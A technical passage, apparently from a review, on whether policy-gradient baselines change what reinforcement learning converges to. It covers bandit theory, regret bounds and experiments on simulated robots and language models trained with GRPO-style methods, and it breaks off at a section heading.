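In practice, baselines usually change during training. The argument about shifted rewards then fails, because the rewards of the new bandit would change from one update to the next. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves convergence for many of these baselines. The baseline may depend in any way on past actions and rewards, but not on the current ones. This allows a running average of the rewards and the exact value baseline, since the past determines the current policy, but it excludes the group mean, which uses responses sampled for the same update. If the best arm is unique and the step size is small enough, the ordinary policy gradient with such a baseline converges with probability 1 to always choosing that arm.

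The theorem's limit on step size depends on how far the baseline is from the rewards. For the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the limit is about 0.079 for any baseline between 0 and 1, but about 0.0008 for a constant baseline of −10. The baseline doesn't change the average update per unit of step size, so training with the poor baseline would take roughly a hundred times as many updates at the largest step size the theorem allows. Larger steps might also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. This is close to the variance-only view, on which a bad baseline slows training but doesn't change the final policy.

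Jia and Ouyang also identify a setting in which the baseline does not affect even the route. In this setting, the noise in the rewards is much larger than the differences between arms, and each update changes the policy's parameters very little. In the limit, the parameters follow a random process whose equation does not contain the baseline, because the noise in the rewards is much larger than the baseline's effect. The bandits in which Chung and colleagues found different routes are at the opposite extreme, since each arm always gives the same reward. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems is closer to those bandits, because the same response always gets the same reward.

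Large models share parameters across responses, which can change what training converges to for reasons unrelated to baselines. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study policies that score each arm by a weighted sum of its features, a short list of numbers describing the arm. Training adjusts only the weights, which all the arms share.

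In one of their examples, four arms with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 have the features (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). Training with the exact gradient and a suitable step size reaches the best arm from every starting point. But if the second and third arms swap features, training from some starting points never reaches the best arm, whatever the step size. The features of the two best arms, (0, −2) and (0, 1), then point in opposite directions, so making one arm more likely makes the other less likely. A policy that mostly chooses the arm with reward 8 can move towards the best arm only through policies with lower expected reward, and gradient ascent does not take such a path. Halfway along the direct path, for instance, all four arms are equally likely and the expected reward is 7.5.

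No baseline can help here, because the exact gradient is the same for all of them. With sampled gradients, a noisy baseline might move a run off the plateau or onto it, but the example does not show how often.

Lin and colleagues also give conditions on the features that rule out these traps. Most importantly, some choice of weights must rank the arms in the same order as their rewards. If the angles between the features also meet a further condition, the algorithm converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size. Both conditions depend on the rewards only through their order, which a constant baseline does not change, so when they hold, the limit is again the same for every constant baseline.

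### How long the limit takes

The theorems about limits give little information about how long training takes, but other results give more. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the ordinary gradient can stay on a plateau for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the plateau can last a thousand times as long. In their analysis, a baseline improves the constants in the convergence rate by reducing the maximum size of the reward minus the baseline, but it doesn't affect whether training converges.

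A simulation by Mei and colleagues complicates this. They used ten arms, with the best arm starting at a probability of 2% or 3%, and compared training without a baseline to training with the running average of past rewards. Both versions eventually found the best arm, but the running average did worse. Mei and colleagues explain that the running average soon settles near the reward of the arm the policy usually draws, so drawing the best arm raises its parameter only a little. This explanation is incomplete, because the running average also reduces how much the best arm's parameter falls when the policy draws another arm, and on average the two effects cancel exactly. If the difference is more than chance, it must come from how the runs spread out around the average path.

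Regret bounds give a more complete account of time. Regret is the total reward that an algorithm loses over n draws compared with always choosing the best arm. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers training without a baseline on k arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Let Δ_min and Δ_max be the smallest and largest differences between the best reward and a lower one. If the step size α is at most Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(nk)), the expected regret is at most a constant times

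k log(n) log(k) / α.

Regret that grows only with the logarithm of n is an excellent result for very large n, but the guarantee is not useful for the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 after a million draws. The largest permitted step size is then about 0.00005, which makes the bound about 900,000 even if the unstated constant is 1. Always drawing the middle arm would give a regret of only 300,000. With a billion draws the guarantee is useful, because the bound is about 2 million and always drawing the middle arm would give a regret of 300 million.

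Jia and Ouyang's bound allows much larger steps. For the same three arms, with a step size of 0.05 and a baseline between 0 and 1, it limits the regret over a million draws to about 1,600. But one of its terms grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten arms and the same smallest and largest differences, the bound is about 30 billion, which is more than the largest possible regret over a million draws. A language model chooses among far more than ten possible responses, so neither bound is useful in practice for language models.

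Some of these guarantees require small steps. Lattimore describes a lower bound for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. If a bandit has one arm slightly worse than the best and many worthless arms, a step size only moderately too large makes the expected regret proportional to the number of draws, even over long runs. Every run can still converge because, as Jia and Ouyang explain, a few runs that stay on a bad arm for an extremely long time can dominate the average.

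The simulations in *Small steps no more* show such runs. The four arms had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with a little noise, and the policy started uniform. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs came very close to the best arm. After a million updates, one run in ten was still far from the optimum at a step size of 100, and three in ten at a step size of 1,000. The runs that succeeded at the largest step size ended much closer to the optimum than any of the runs with small steps.

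The same bandit shows how much a baseline can matter within a training budget, even when it doesn't change the limit. With no noise, no baseline and a step size of 1,000, a single draw of the arm that pays 0.05 puts its parameter 50 above those of the arms not yet eliminated. If that is the first draw, the chance of drawing any other arm falls to about 6 in 10^22. By the theorem, another arm will come up eventually, but at a billion draws per second the average wait would be about 55,000 years. Half of all runs get stuck like this, because the two arms with positive rewards are equally likely to come up first. With a baseline of 0.1, only the best arm has a positive advantage. Each draw of another arm practically eliminates it, so the best arm has almost all the probability after at most three draws.

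A guarantee about the limit still has some practical use. If an ordinary policy gradient run on a bandit stays on a poor arm, the theorem implies that it is on a plateau rather than permanently stuck, so smaller steps or a better starting point should help. But the reward curve looks the same in both cases. When a run stops after a few hundred or a few thousand updates, the baseline can change the final policy if a few samples can move the policy a long way. The baseline matters much less if the steps are small enough for sampling noise to average out before the policy moves far.

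## Whether the effects appear in large neural networks

In deep networks, a crude baseline can lead to much lower reward within a training budget, while refining a reasonable baseline usually makes little difference. It is much less clear whether baselines affect what large networks eventually learn. Most experiments at this scale change the baseline together with something else, such as the size of the updates or the weight of each prompt, and most report only a final score.

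### Value networks and simulated robots

Before language models, researchers mostly studied these questions on simulated robots, with small networks and a learned value function as the baseline. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, examined PPO and the older TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. With typical batches of about 2,000 state-action pairs, gradient estimates from separate batches were often only weakly correlated. The value network fit its training targets well but predicted the true returns poorly, so it reduced variance much less than an exact value function would have.

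Small details of the code also had large effects. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents with all sixteen combinations of four of these details, including reward scaling and network initialization. They concluded that such details accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), varying over 50 design choices. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch (the part of a batch used for one update) made little difference. Normalizing the value network's targets was crucial on two tasks and harmful on another. Clipping the value network's loss, as PPO often does, hurt performance.

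None of this isolates the baseline, because the value network usually enters the advantage twice. A common estimate of the advantage looks k steps ahead:

A = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t),

where γ is the discount factor and V is the value network's prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual choice in these studies, averages such estimates over different values of k. The last term, V(s_t), is a baseline. If it is wrong by 0.5, every action in that state looks better or worse by the same amount, which affects only the noise. But V(s_{t+k}) stands in for rewards that the agent has not yet collected. If that prediction is 0.5 too high, actions that lead to that state look better than they are, and the average update changes. A better value network can therefore help for reasons that have nothing to do with baselines.

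### The mirage of action-dependent baselines

Around 2017, several groups reported large gains from baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. Such a baseline would normally bias the update, so these methods add a correction term, the gradient of the baseline's average over actions. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether lower variance explained the gains.

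"The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning" splits the variance of the gradient estimate into parts due to which states the agent visits, which action it samples there, and what happens afterwards. The baseline affects only the part due to the sampled action. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, most of the variance came from later events when the algorithm used full discounted returns, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped very little. With generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the ones the networks learned left about as much variance as a learned baseline that depends only on the state.

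Tucker and colleagues then looked for the source of the gains in the published code. In a method called Q-Prop, the program divided the main term by the standard deviation σ of the batch's advantages but did not divide the correction term. If g is the true gradient and c the correction, the average update becomes

(g − c)/σ + c.

This equals g when σ is 1. When σ is 10, it is 0.1g + 0.9c, so most of the update comes from the learned baseline function instead of measured returns. Over ten random seeds, with batches of 5,000 steps, this biased version outperformed TRPO on Humanoid and a simpler running robot. When Tucker and colleagues divided both terms by σ, which removed the bias, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO.

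Another method had reportedly reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Its value network was undertrained, and an ordinary state-dependent baseline achieved a comparable reduction. The method's code also fitted the baseline to the current batch before using it on that batch, so each sample influenced its own baseline. The resulting bias gave the best results on Humanoid but made training unstable on the other robot.

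Researchers had thus attributed gains to variance reduction when they came from a change in the average update. This supports the view that practical training breaks the invariance, and it shows how easily researchers can mistake such a change for a reduction in noise. Tucker and colleagues also improved the value network's predictions by giving it the time left in the episode, and across five seeds this outperformed TRPO with either kind of extra baseline. Because they used GAE, that improvement may also come partly from less biased advantages.

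### Rescaling advantages in language models

The largest language model study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of scaling the advantage and keeps the baseline fixed. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its main tests trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in each update. The study fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate how fast the pass rate rises and the ceiling it approaches.

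All three variants subtracted the group mean. One divided the result by the group's standard deviation, another by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the third did not divide. They performed about equally well. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes a similar comparison with no significant difference in test performance or in how fast responses grew longer.

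Khatri and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of responses fixed, and the curves hardly changed. This is indirect evidence about baselines, because the baseline is the group mean, which is more accurate in larger groups. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the standard deviation of the group mean is 0.18 with 8 responses and 0.09 with 32. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this accuracy, because each update with 32 responses per prompt also covered a quarter as many prompts.

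The study can't detect small effects, such as a change of one percentage point in the fitted ceiling, because three repetitions of the final recipe gave a margin of ±0.02. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer in higher precision, which makes the generating and training programs agree more closely, the ceiling of their initial recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had combined it with their other improvements. An off-policy mismatch could therefore lower the ceiling far more than an imperfect choice of advantage scaling, but only in a recipe that was sensitive to the mismatch.

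Scaling by the standard deviation does matter when the rewards in a group or batch are nearly equal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. In one variant, they subtracted the whole batch's mean reward from each response's reward. On easy problems, the model soon got almost everything right, so the standard deviation became tiny and dividing by it made the updates very large. Removing the division while keeping the batch mean made training more stable and the model more accurate. On hard problems, where rewards still varied, removing it had little effect. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked best in their tests.

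Using the batch mean does change the baseline, and in theory for the worse. Suppose the batch mean is 0.5 and the model solves a particular prompt 90% of the time. Right answers then have an advantage of 0.5, instead of the 0.1 they would have with the prompt's own mean as the baseline, and the average squared advantage is 0.25 instead of 0.09. The updates for that prompt are noisier and push strongly towards whatever the model already does. In the runs that Liu and colleagues compared, however, the standard deviation caused the trouble.

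With graded rewards, the problem can arise in any group of similar responses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the quality gap in the second group is a tenth as large. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a constant, instead of dividing by the standard deviation, led to faster learning and a higher peak.

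### Moving the baseline in language models

Fewer experiments change the baseline itself. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) does so as part of a method that generates many responses and trains on a selected few. Suppose two of eight responses are right, and the program keeps both along with two wrong ones. If the baseline is the mean reward of all eight, 0.25, the advantages are 0.75 for the right responses and −0.25 for the wrong ones kept. If it is the mean of the kept four, 0.5, they are 0.5 and −0.5. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, computing the mean and standard deviation from the kept responses worked better than computing them from all the responses.

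The usual invariance proof doesn't apply here because the program selects responses by reward, so the scores of the kept responses no longer average to zero. If rewards are 1 or 0, the baseline changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of any single prompt's average update. The experiment changed both the mean and the standard deviation, so either change could have caused the improvement.

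In a more direct comparison, Decugis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competitive programming with several kinds of advantage, then tested it on 454 newer problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of problems the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@100 is the percentage it solves at least once in 100 attempts.

| Training | Treatment of rewards | pass@1 | pass@100 |
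|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed baseline | 29.4 | 55.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | 37.4 | 62.5 |
| AsymGRPO | Group mean, failures count double | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Power | Group mean, hard prompts count more | 40.3 | 66.0 |
| FADE | Both weights adjusted during training | 40.7 | 68.2 |

The eight-point gap between REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO is the best evidence at this scale that a baseline can matter a lot, because on-policy the two methods have the same average update, up to a constant factor. (The paper describes REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 in one place and 1 and −1 in another, so its baseline is either 0 or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.) The variance-only view can easily explain the gap. If the model never solves a prompt, subtracting the group mean gives every response an advantage of zero, while a baseline of 0.5 lowers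 the probability of every sampled response. These updates average to zero, so they add only noise. A baseline of 0 adds the same kind of noise on prompts that the model always solves.

Refinements to the group mean had smaller effects. Doubling the weight of failures lowered both scores slightly, but on an older version of the benchmark it raised pass@1 from 52.6 to 53.4. Giving hard prompts more weight helped more, but that changes the objective rather than the baseline. On a 32-billion-parameter model, FADE's pass@1 was about one point above Dr. GRPO's, within the reported margins.

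Decugis and colleagues also examined which parameters had changed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, when failures had extra weight, between 88% and 97% of the change was in the output head, the final layer, which computes a score for each possible token. When successes and failures were balanced, the share was below 10%. The main direction of change in the output head moved more than 99.9% of the vocabulary the same way, including Thai and Arabic tokens that have no use in a programming task. This fits their theory that Adam raises the scores of tokens the model never samples.

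In the 32-billion-parameter model, the output head accounted for only 4% of the change with extra weight on failures and 0.7% without it. Decugis and colleagues conclude that the effect weakens with scale. But the larger model's training weighted failures only 1.25 times as heavily as successes, compared with 2 to 3.3 times for the smaller models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of the weighting.

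It also does not establish that Adam is responsible. The argument for Adam depends on the samples being on-policy, so that the imbalance only rescales each prompt's average update and any change in entropy has to come from the optimizer. But the programming runs used samples up to 30 updates old and clipped the importance ratios. Under those conditions, extra weight on failures also pushes the policy away from its recent behaviour on average, which could raise entropy with any optimizer.

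### A floor under the group mean

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions, with a reward of 1 or 0.5 for preferring the right one and −1 or −2 otherwise. (This is not the Garg of the earlier bandit study.) In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125, and training reinforced it. In an early batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages. CoRPO raises the baseline from the group mean to zero whenever the mean is negative, so a wrong judgement can never have a positive advantage.

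With on-policy samples, reinforcing a failure does not distort the average update. The less bad failure gains probability while the worse ones lose it, and better responses raise the mean as soon as they appear. The floor changes the average update very little. As in the earlier example with eight responses, the plain group mean shrinks every difference between rewards by one-eighth. With the floor, the differences shrink by between zero and one-eighth, and their order stays the same. This calculation leaves out any division by the standard deviation and a filter that discarded groups with identical rewards. The filter reduces the weight of the hardest prompts under the floor but not under the group mean.

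CoRPO is close to a test of the commitment view in a large network. It changes the sign of many advantages while nearly preserving the average update. The runs used each batch of fresh samples for one update, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Garg and colleagues cite *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* for the idea that baselines control how aggressive the updates are.

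The results fit that idea. Halfway through training on programming tasks, the model with the floor solved 75.6% of hard programming items at least once in sixteen attempts, and the model with the plain mean solved 87.0%. By the end of training, the first had risen to 80.9% and the second had fallen to 81.7%. The plain mean had mostly raised the probability of right answers that were already likely, while the floor had raised likely and unlikely ones about equally.

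The model with the floor also did slightly better on the kind of task it had not trained on. After training on programming, it averaged 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for the plain mean, and 65.5% on programming, compared with 67.1%. After training on mathematics, it averaged 47.2% on programming, compared with 47.0% for the plain mean, and 61.5% on mathematics, compared with 63.0%.

These differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. The mathematics test had only 157 items, so the largest overall gain in the share solved at least once, from 88.8% to 90.1%, amounts to about two items. Decugis and colleagues got a similarly weak result when they tested their programming models on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Giving failures double weight raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 43.1%, with margins of about five points on each figure. Two weak results in the same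 direction make it plausible, but don't establish, that higher baselines help a model generalize.

### What can hide or replace a baseline's effect

Large batches weaken commitment because they average out the randomness in individual samples. In the earlier two-armed bandit, a baseline of 2 gave a single-sample update with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so many updates pointed the wrong way. With 768 samples, as in Khatri and colleagues' main runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.027, and almost every update points the right way whichever of the earlier baselines the algorithm uses.

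This overstates the benefit for a language model, because the 768 responses are spread over 48 prompts, with sixteen for each. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, all sixteen attempts fail in 85% of groups. With the group mean as the baseline, those groups contribute no gradient, while a higher baseline pushes the policy away from all sixteen failures. Large batches can help with such a prompt only if what the model learns from other prompts carries over to it.

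The evidence on batch size is mixed. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches slowed early learning but raised the level at which performance plateaued. *Magistral* reports little dependence on batch size for a 3-billion-parameter model, but worse results when the program split each batch into more than two minibatches. Splitting makes the later updates more off-policy. It can also make any normalization noisier, because many PPO programs compute the mean and standard deviation from each minibatch (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

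Unlike baselines, entropy bonuses and penalties for moving away from the starting model change which policy is best. With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the best policy on a bandit gives each arm a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the arm's reward. For the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and τ = 0.1, that is about 95% for the best arm and 5% for the middle one. The bonus also tends to pull a policy back if it has settled too firmly on the middle arm, so an experiment that includes it could find no effect of the baseline even if there would have been one without the bonus.

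With a KL penalty towards the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each arm's starting probability by exp(r/τ), a standard result that *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* also uses. The earlier runs started with probabilities of 0.6%, 11.9% and 87.6%. With τ = 0.1, the best arm's higher reward exactly offsets its lower starting probability, and the best policy picks each of the top two arms 49.8% of the time. Here the starting model and the strength of the penalty determine the final mixture, and the baseline can only affect how training reaches it.

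KL penalties cannot explain why the three ways of scaling advantages performed alike in Khatri and colleagues' study, because their runs didn't use one. But their recipe had other safeguards, including clipping importance ratios in a way that helps maintain entropy. The final version also dropped groups with identical rewards and permanently removed prompts once the model solved 90% of attempts. These filters would hide much of the difference between a fixed baseline and the group mean, because the two differ most on those prompts.

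Ordinary regularization can also affect results more than the choice of baseline does. Garg and colleagues trained CoRPO with and without weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters. After 200 updates, CoRPO solved 89% of programming items at least once in sixteen attempts without weight decay, compared with 83% with it. That gap is several times the overall difference between the floor and the plain mean, though it narrowed with longer training.

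### Separating the explanations

None of these language model experiments compares two baselines that produce equal variance, as Chung and colleagues did for bandits, but such a test would be easy to approximate. With rewards of 1 and 0, the minimum-variance baseline equals the success rate if the scores of right and wrong answers have the same average squared length. Raising or lowering the baseline by 0.1 from there would then add the same amount of variance. If the two runs still differed when trained on fresh samples, variance alone could not explain the difference. Arnal and colleagues varied this shift, but on samples up to 250 updates old, where it also changes the average update.

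Decugis and colleagues calculate that using the success rate as the baseline keeps the mean squared update within 10% of its minimum, as long as neither correct nor incorrect answers have more than about 1.86 times the squared score length of the other. This may be why baselines better than the group mean help so little. They expect the best baseline to lie below the mean because failures are often longer, whereas Han and Hu expect it to lie above. Which is right probably depends on the task, particularly on how many failures are responses cut off at the length limit.

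Repeated training runs are also scarce. The error margins in Decugis and colleagues' tables come from resampling a trained model's answers, so they don't include variation between training runs. Each model is scored near its peak, which for the smaller model came after between 17,500 and 50,000 updates. These scores don't show where training would have settled, though choosing the peak makes sense for finding the best model.

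Models with similar final rewards can also differ greatly in what they have learned. Two of the methods that Decugis and colleagues applied to the 32-billion-parameter model weight successes in the same proportions across prompts but weight failures differently. Relative to a success, the Power method gives each failure three times as much weight as its asymmetric variant does on a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time, and a third as much on a prompt that it solves three-quarters of the time.

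After training on programming, the two models had similar pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench: 61.2% and 62.8%. On AIME 2024, which neither had trained on, the Power model scored 41.2% and the asymmetric one 70.3%. On AIME 2025, they scored 27.4% and 58.7%. Testing only on programming would therefore have missed a large difference between the models. The baseline is only one possible cause, because the methods also weight prompts differently, and a single run of each could differ by chance.

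## Whether gradient noise chooses among equally rewarded policies

When several policies earn exactly the same reward, the expected gradient does not favour any of them. Only noise in the sampled updates can move training from one to another, and the baseline affects the size of that noise. The theory suggests that the baseline mostly determines how soon and how firmly a run settles on one of the tied policies, not which one it settles on. There is very little experimental evidence for or against this.

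### The size and direction of the noise

The variance formula V(b) adds up the noise over all the policy's parameters. The covariance matrix also records how the noise in one parameter goes together with the noise in another. With s for the score, written as a column of numbers, and sᵀ for the same numbers as a row, it is

C(b) = E[(r − b)² s sᵀ] − ∇J ∇Jᵀ.

If every action the policy takes earns the same reward c, then ∇J is zero and (r − b)² is the same for every sample, so

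C(b) = (c − b)² F, where F = E[s sᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the policy's probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. F does not depend on b, so among tied actions the baseline changes the size of the noise but not its direction. The noise disappears if b = c. With any other baseline, a softmax policy always has some noise, which fades only as one action's probability approaches 1. If the grader is noisy, with variance σ², the factor becomes (c − b)² + σ², and no baseline can remove the gradient noise.

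When many prompts share one fixed baseline, its value can also change the direction of the gradient noise. Suppose a model always earns a reward of 1 on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one. All the noise comes from the easy prompt if the baseline is 0, and from the hard prompt if it is 1. The two prompts may depend on different parameters, so the baseline determines which parts of the model drift at random. A group-mean baseline removes the noise from both prompts, because every response in a group earns the same reward.

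### Two arms with the same reward

The simplest tie is a bandit with two arms that both pay 1. Let p be the probability of the first arm, and track the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal the difference between the two arms' parameters. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, drawing the first arm changes the log-odds by 2α(1 − b)(1 − p), and drawing the second changes them by −2α(1 − b)p. The average change is zero for every baseline. The variance of a single step is

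4α²(1 − b)² p(1 − p).

When b = 1, every update is zero. The value baseline, the minimum-variance baseline and the group mean all equal 1 here, so none of them changes the policy.

With any other baseline, the log-odds follow a random walk whose steps average zero and never exceed a fixed size. Such a walk either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. It cannot converge here, because at any finite log-odds the next step has a definite size that isn't zero. Every run therefore comes close to always choosing one arm, later comes close to always choosing the other, and keeps switching. (The convergence proofs for the ordinary gradient assume that there are no ties.)

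The switches take longer and longer. If α(1 − b) is 0.1, the log-odds typically take about 100 updates to shift by 1 when p is 0.5, but about 3,800 when p is 0.993. A run that stops after a fixed number of updates can therefore seem to have settled permanently on one arm.

With small steps, the baseline affects how soon the policy gets close to one arm but not its chance of approaching each arm. A run that starts with p at 70% has about a 58% chance of reaching 99.3% before it falls to 0.7%, for any baseline b other than 1. Reaching either threshold takes a hundred times as many updates with b = 0.9 as with b = 0, and a quarter as many with b = −1. Baselines of 0 and 2 give the same speed, even though b = 0 reinforces every sampled arm and b = 2 discourages it.

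Under natural policy gradient, the average change in the log-odds is still zero, but the variance is α²(1 − b)² / (p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. If b is below 1, every draw raises the sampled arm's parameter by at least α(1 − b). With b = 0, α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, there is an 82% chance that the first arm drawn is the only one ever drawn. Every run eventually settles on drawing a single arm, and with equal starting probabilities each arm is equally likely to be the one.

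| Algorithm | Baseline | Long-run behaviour with two tied arms |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | Stays at the starting policy |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | Any other | Wanders between the arms, ever more slowly |
| Natural policy gradient | Below 1 | Locks onto an arbitrary arm |
| Natural policy gradient | Above 1 | Never settles |

Under natural policy gradient, baselines of 0 and 2 give updates with the same mean and variance at every policy, but only a baseline of 0 makes the policy lock onto one action. The commitment effect occurs here even though the actions are equally rewarded.

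### When the model still makes mistakes

In most training, the tied options compete with worse ones. The expected gradient then does favour one of the tied options, for a reason that has nothing to do with quality. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives how the log-odds between two arms change over time. If the two arms tie for best, the average change per update is

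α (π₁ − π₂) R,

where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities and R is the regret, the gap between the best reward and the policy's average reward. As long as the policy still makes mistakes, whichever tied arm is more likely gains on the other.

This effect can be large. For example, suppose three arms pay 1, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. Under the exact gradient, the two good arms reach about 82% and 17% by the time the bad arm falls to 1%, and about 93% and 7% by the time it falls to 0.1%. In the limit, the first arm's probability approaches 100%. The baseline cannot cause this, because the exact gradient is the same for every baseline.

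Noise matters most when the tied arms start with equal probability, because it determines which one gains the first small lead. Lattimore studied a near-tie of this kind, with two good arms, many bad ones and noisy rewards. As the bad arms lose probability, training effectively settles on one of the two good arms at random. By his approximation, if the better arm's average reward is 0.002 higher and the step size is 0.01, the better arm takes the lead only about 52% of the time. His simulations of the ordinary discrete algorithm show the same behaviour, but suggest that it requires more than three arms.

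The noise in Lattimore's model comes from the rewards, and a constant baseline drops out of his equations. When rewards are fixed, as with a program that checks answers, the randomness comes from which arm the policy draws, and the baseline matters. Suppose the arms pay 1, 1 and 0, and the policy is equally likely to draw either good arm. The variance of the change in their log-odds per step is then α²(1 − b)² times the probability of drawing a good arm. When the policy draws a good arm half the time, this is 0.5α² with no baseline and 0.125α² with the value baseline. When it does so 90% of the time, the variances are 0.9α² and 0.009α². With the value baseline, luck therefore affects the choice between the good arms mainly early in training, whereas with no baseline it continues to affect the choice after the policy has stopped making mistakes.

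### Noise as a regularizer

Many researchers believe that gradient noise favors some solutions over others. In supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, updates are noisy because each uses a small random batch of those examples. This noise may act as an implicit regularizer, steering training towards solutions that work better on new data even though the objective has no term that favors them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) traces the idea to Keskar and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that noisy updates keep training out of sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply if the parameters move slightly, so that it ends in flat minima, where the loss rises slowly. Later work treated the noise as a kind of temperature that helps training escape from sharp minima.

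In theory, gradient noise can favour flatter minima very strongly. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compares two minima with equal loss, using a measure of sharpness based on the Fisher matrix. In the long run, the odds in favour of the flatter minimum are roughly the sharper one's sharpness divided by the flatter one's, raised to half the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and a 10% difference in sharpness, the odds are about 117 to 1. The formula assumes equal curvature in every direction, which is not true of real networks.

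Theorists disagree about how the amount of noise affects this preference. In the same paper, less noise, meaning a smaller step size relative to the batch size, strengthens the preference. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that more noise makes a run more likely to end in a flat valley, because it delays the point at which the run gets stuck. The two results may be compatible, since the first describes where an endless run spends its time and the second describes where a finite run stops.

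Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, doubt that noise favours flatness at all. They solved a model of a deep linear network that has infinitely many equally good solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp. According to their analysis, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, acts as if it minimizes

average loss + (step size / 4) × average squared length of the batch gradient.

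Among equally good solutions, training with noisy gradients settles on those where the gradient fluctuates least. These are the flattest solutions if the labels are equally noisy for every output of the network. If some outputs have much noisier labels than others, training can move towards sharper solutions even though flatter ones exist. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. In their solvable model, the drift towards sharper solutions stopped when they computed the gradient from all the data at once.

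Applying this to reinforcement learning relies on an unproven analogy in which the baseline corresponds to label noise. If b equals the tied reward, the gradient noise vanishes at every tied policy, as it does in a network that fits every label perfectly. With any other baseline, noise remains even after the policy stops making mistakes, as it does when some labels are wrong.

The analogy with supervised learning is weakest where the policy generates its own data. Supervised training keeps revisiting every example, but a policy that rarely chooses an action gets few samples of it, so the noise fades near a deterministic policy whether or not that policy would generalize well. In the tied bandit with small steps, the log-odds spend about 25 times as long around p = 0.99 as around p = 0.5. This resembles Xu and colleagues' preference for small fluctuations, but it happens only because the policy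 seldom draws the other arm. Changing the baseline does not affect the preference unless b is exactly 1, because the factor (1 − b)² cancels out of the comparison.

In a large network with one baseline b for many prompts, the direction of the gradient noise depends on b, so b could also affect which of the equally rewarded policies training favours. Work on flat minima in reinforcement learning has concentrated on a different cause, entropy bonuses. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites findings that these bonuses smooth the objective and lead to flatter solutions.

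### A model in which noise decides where training settles

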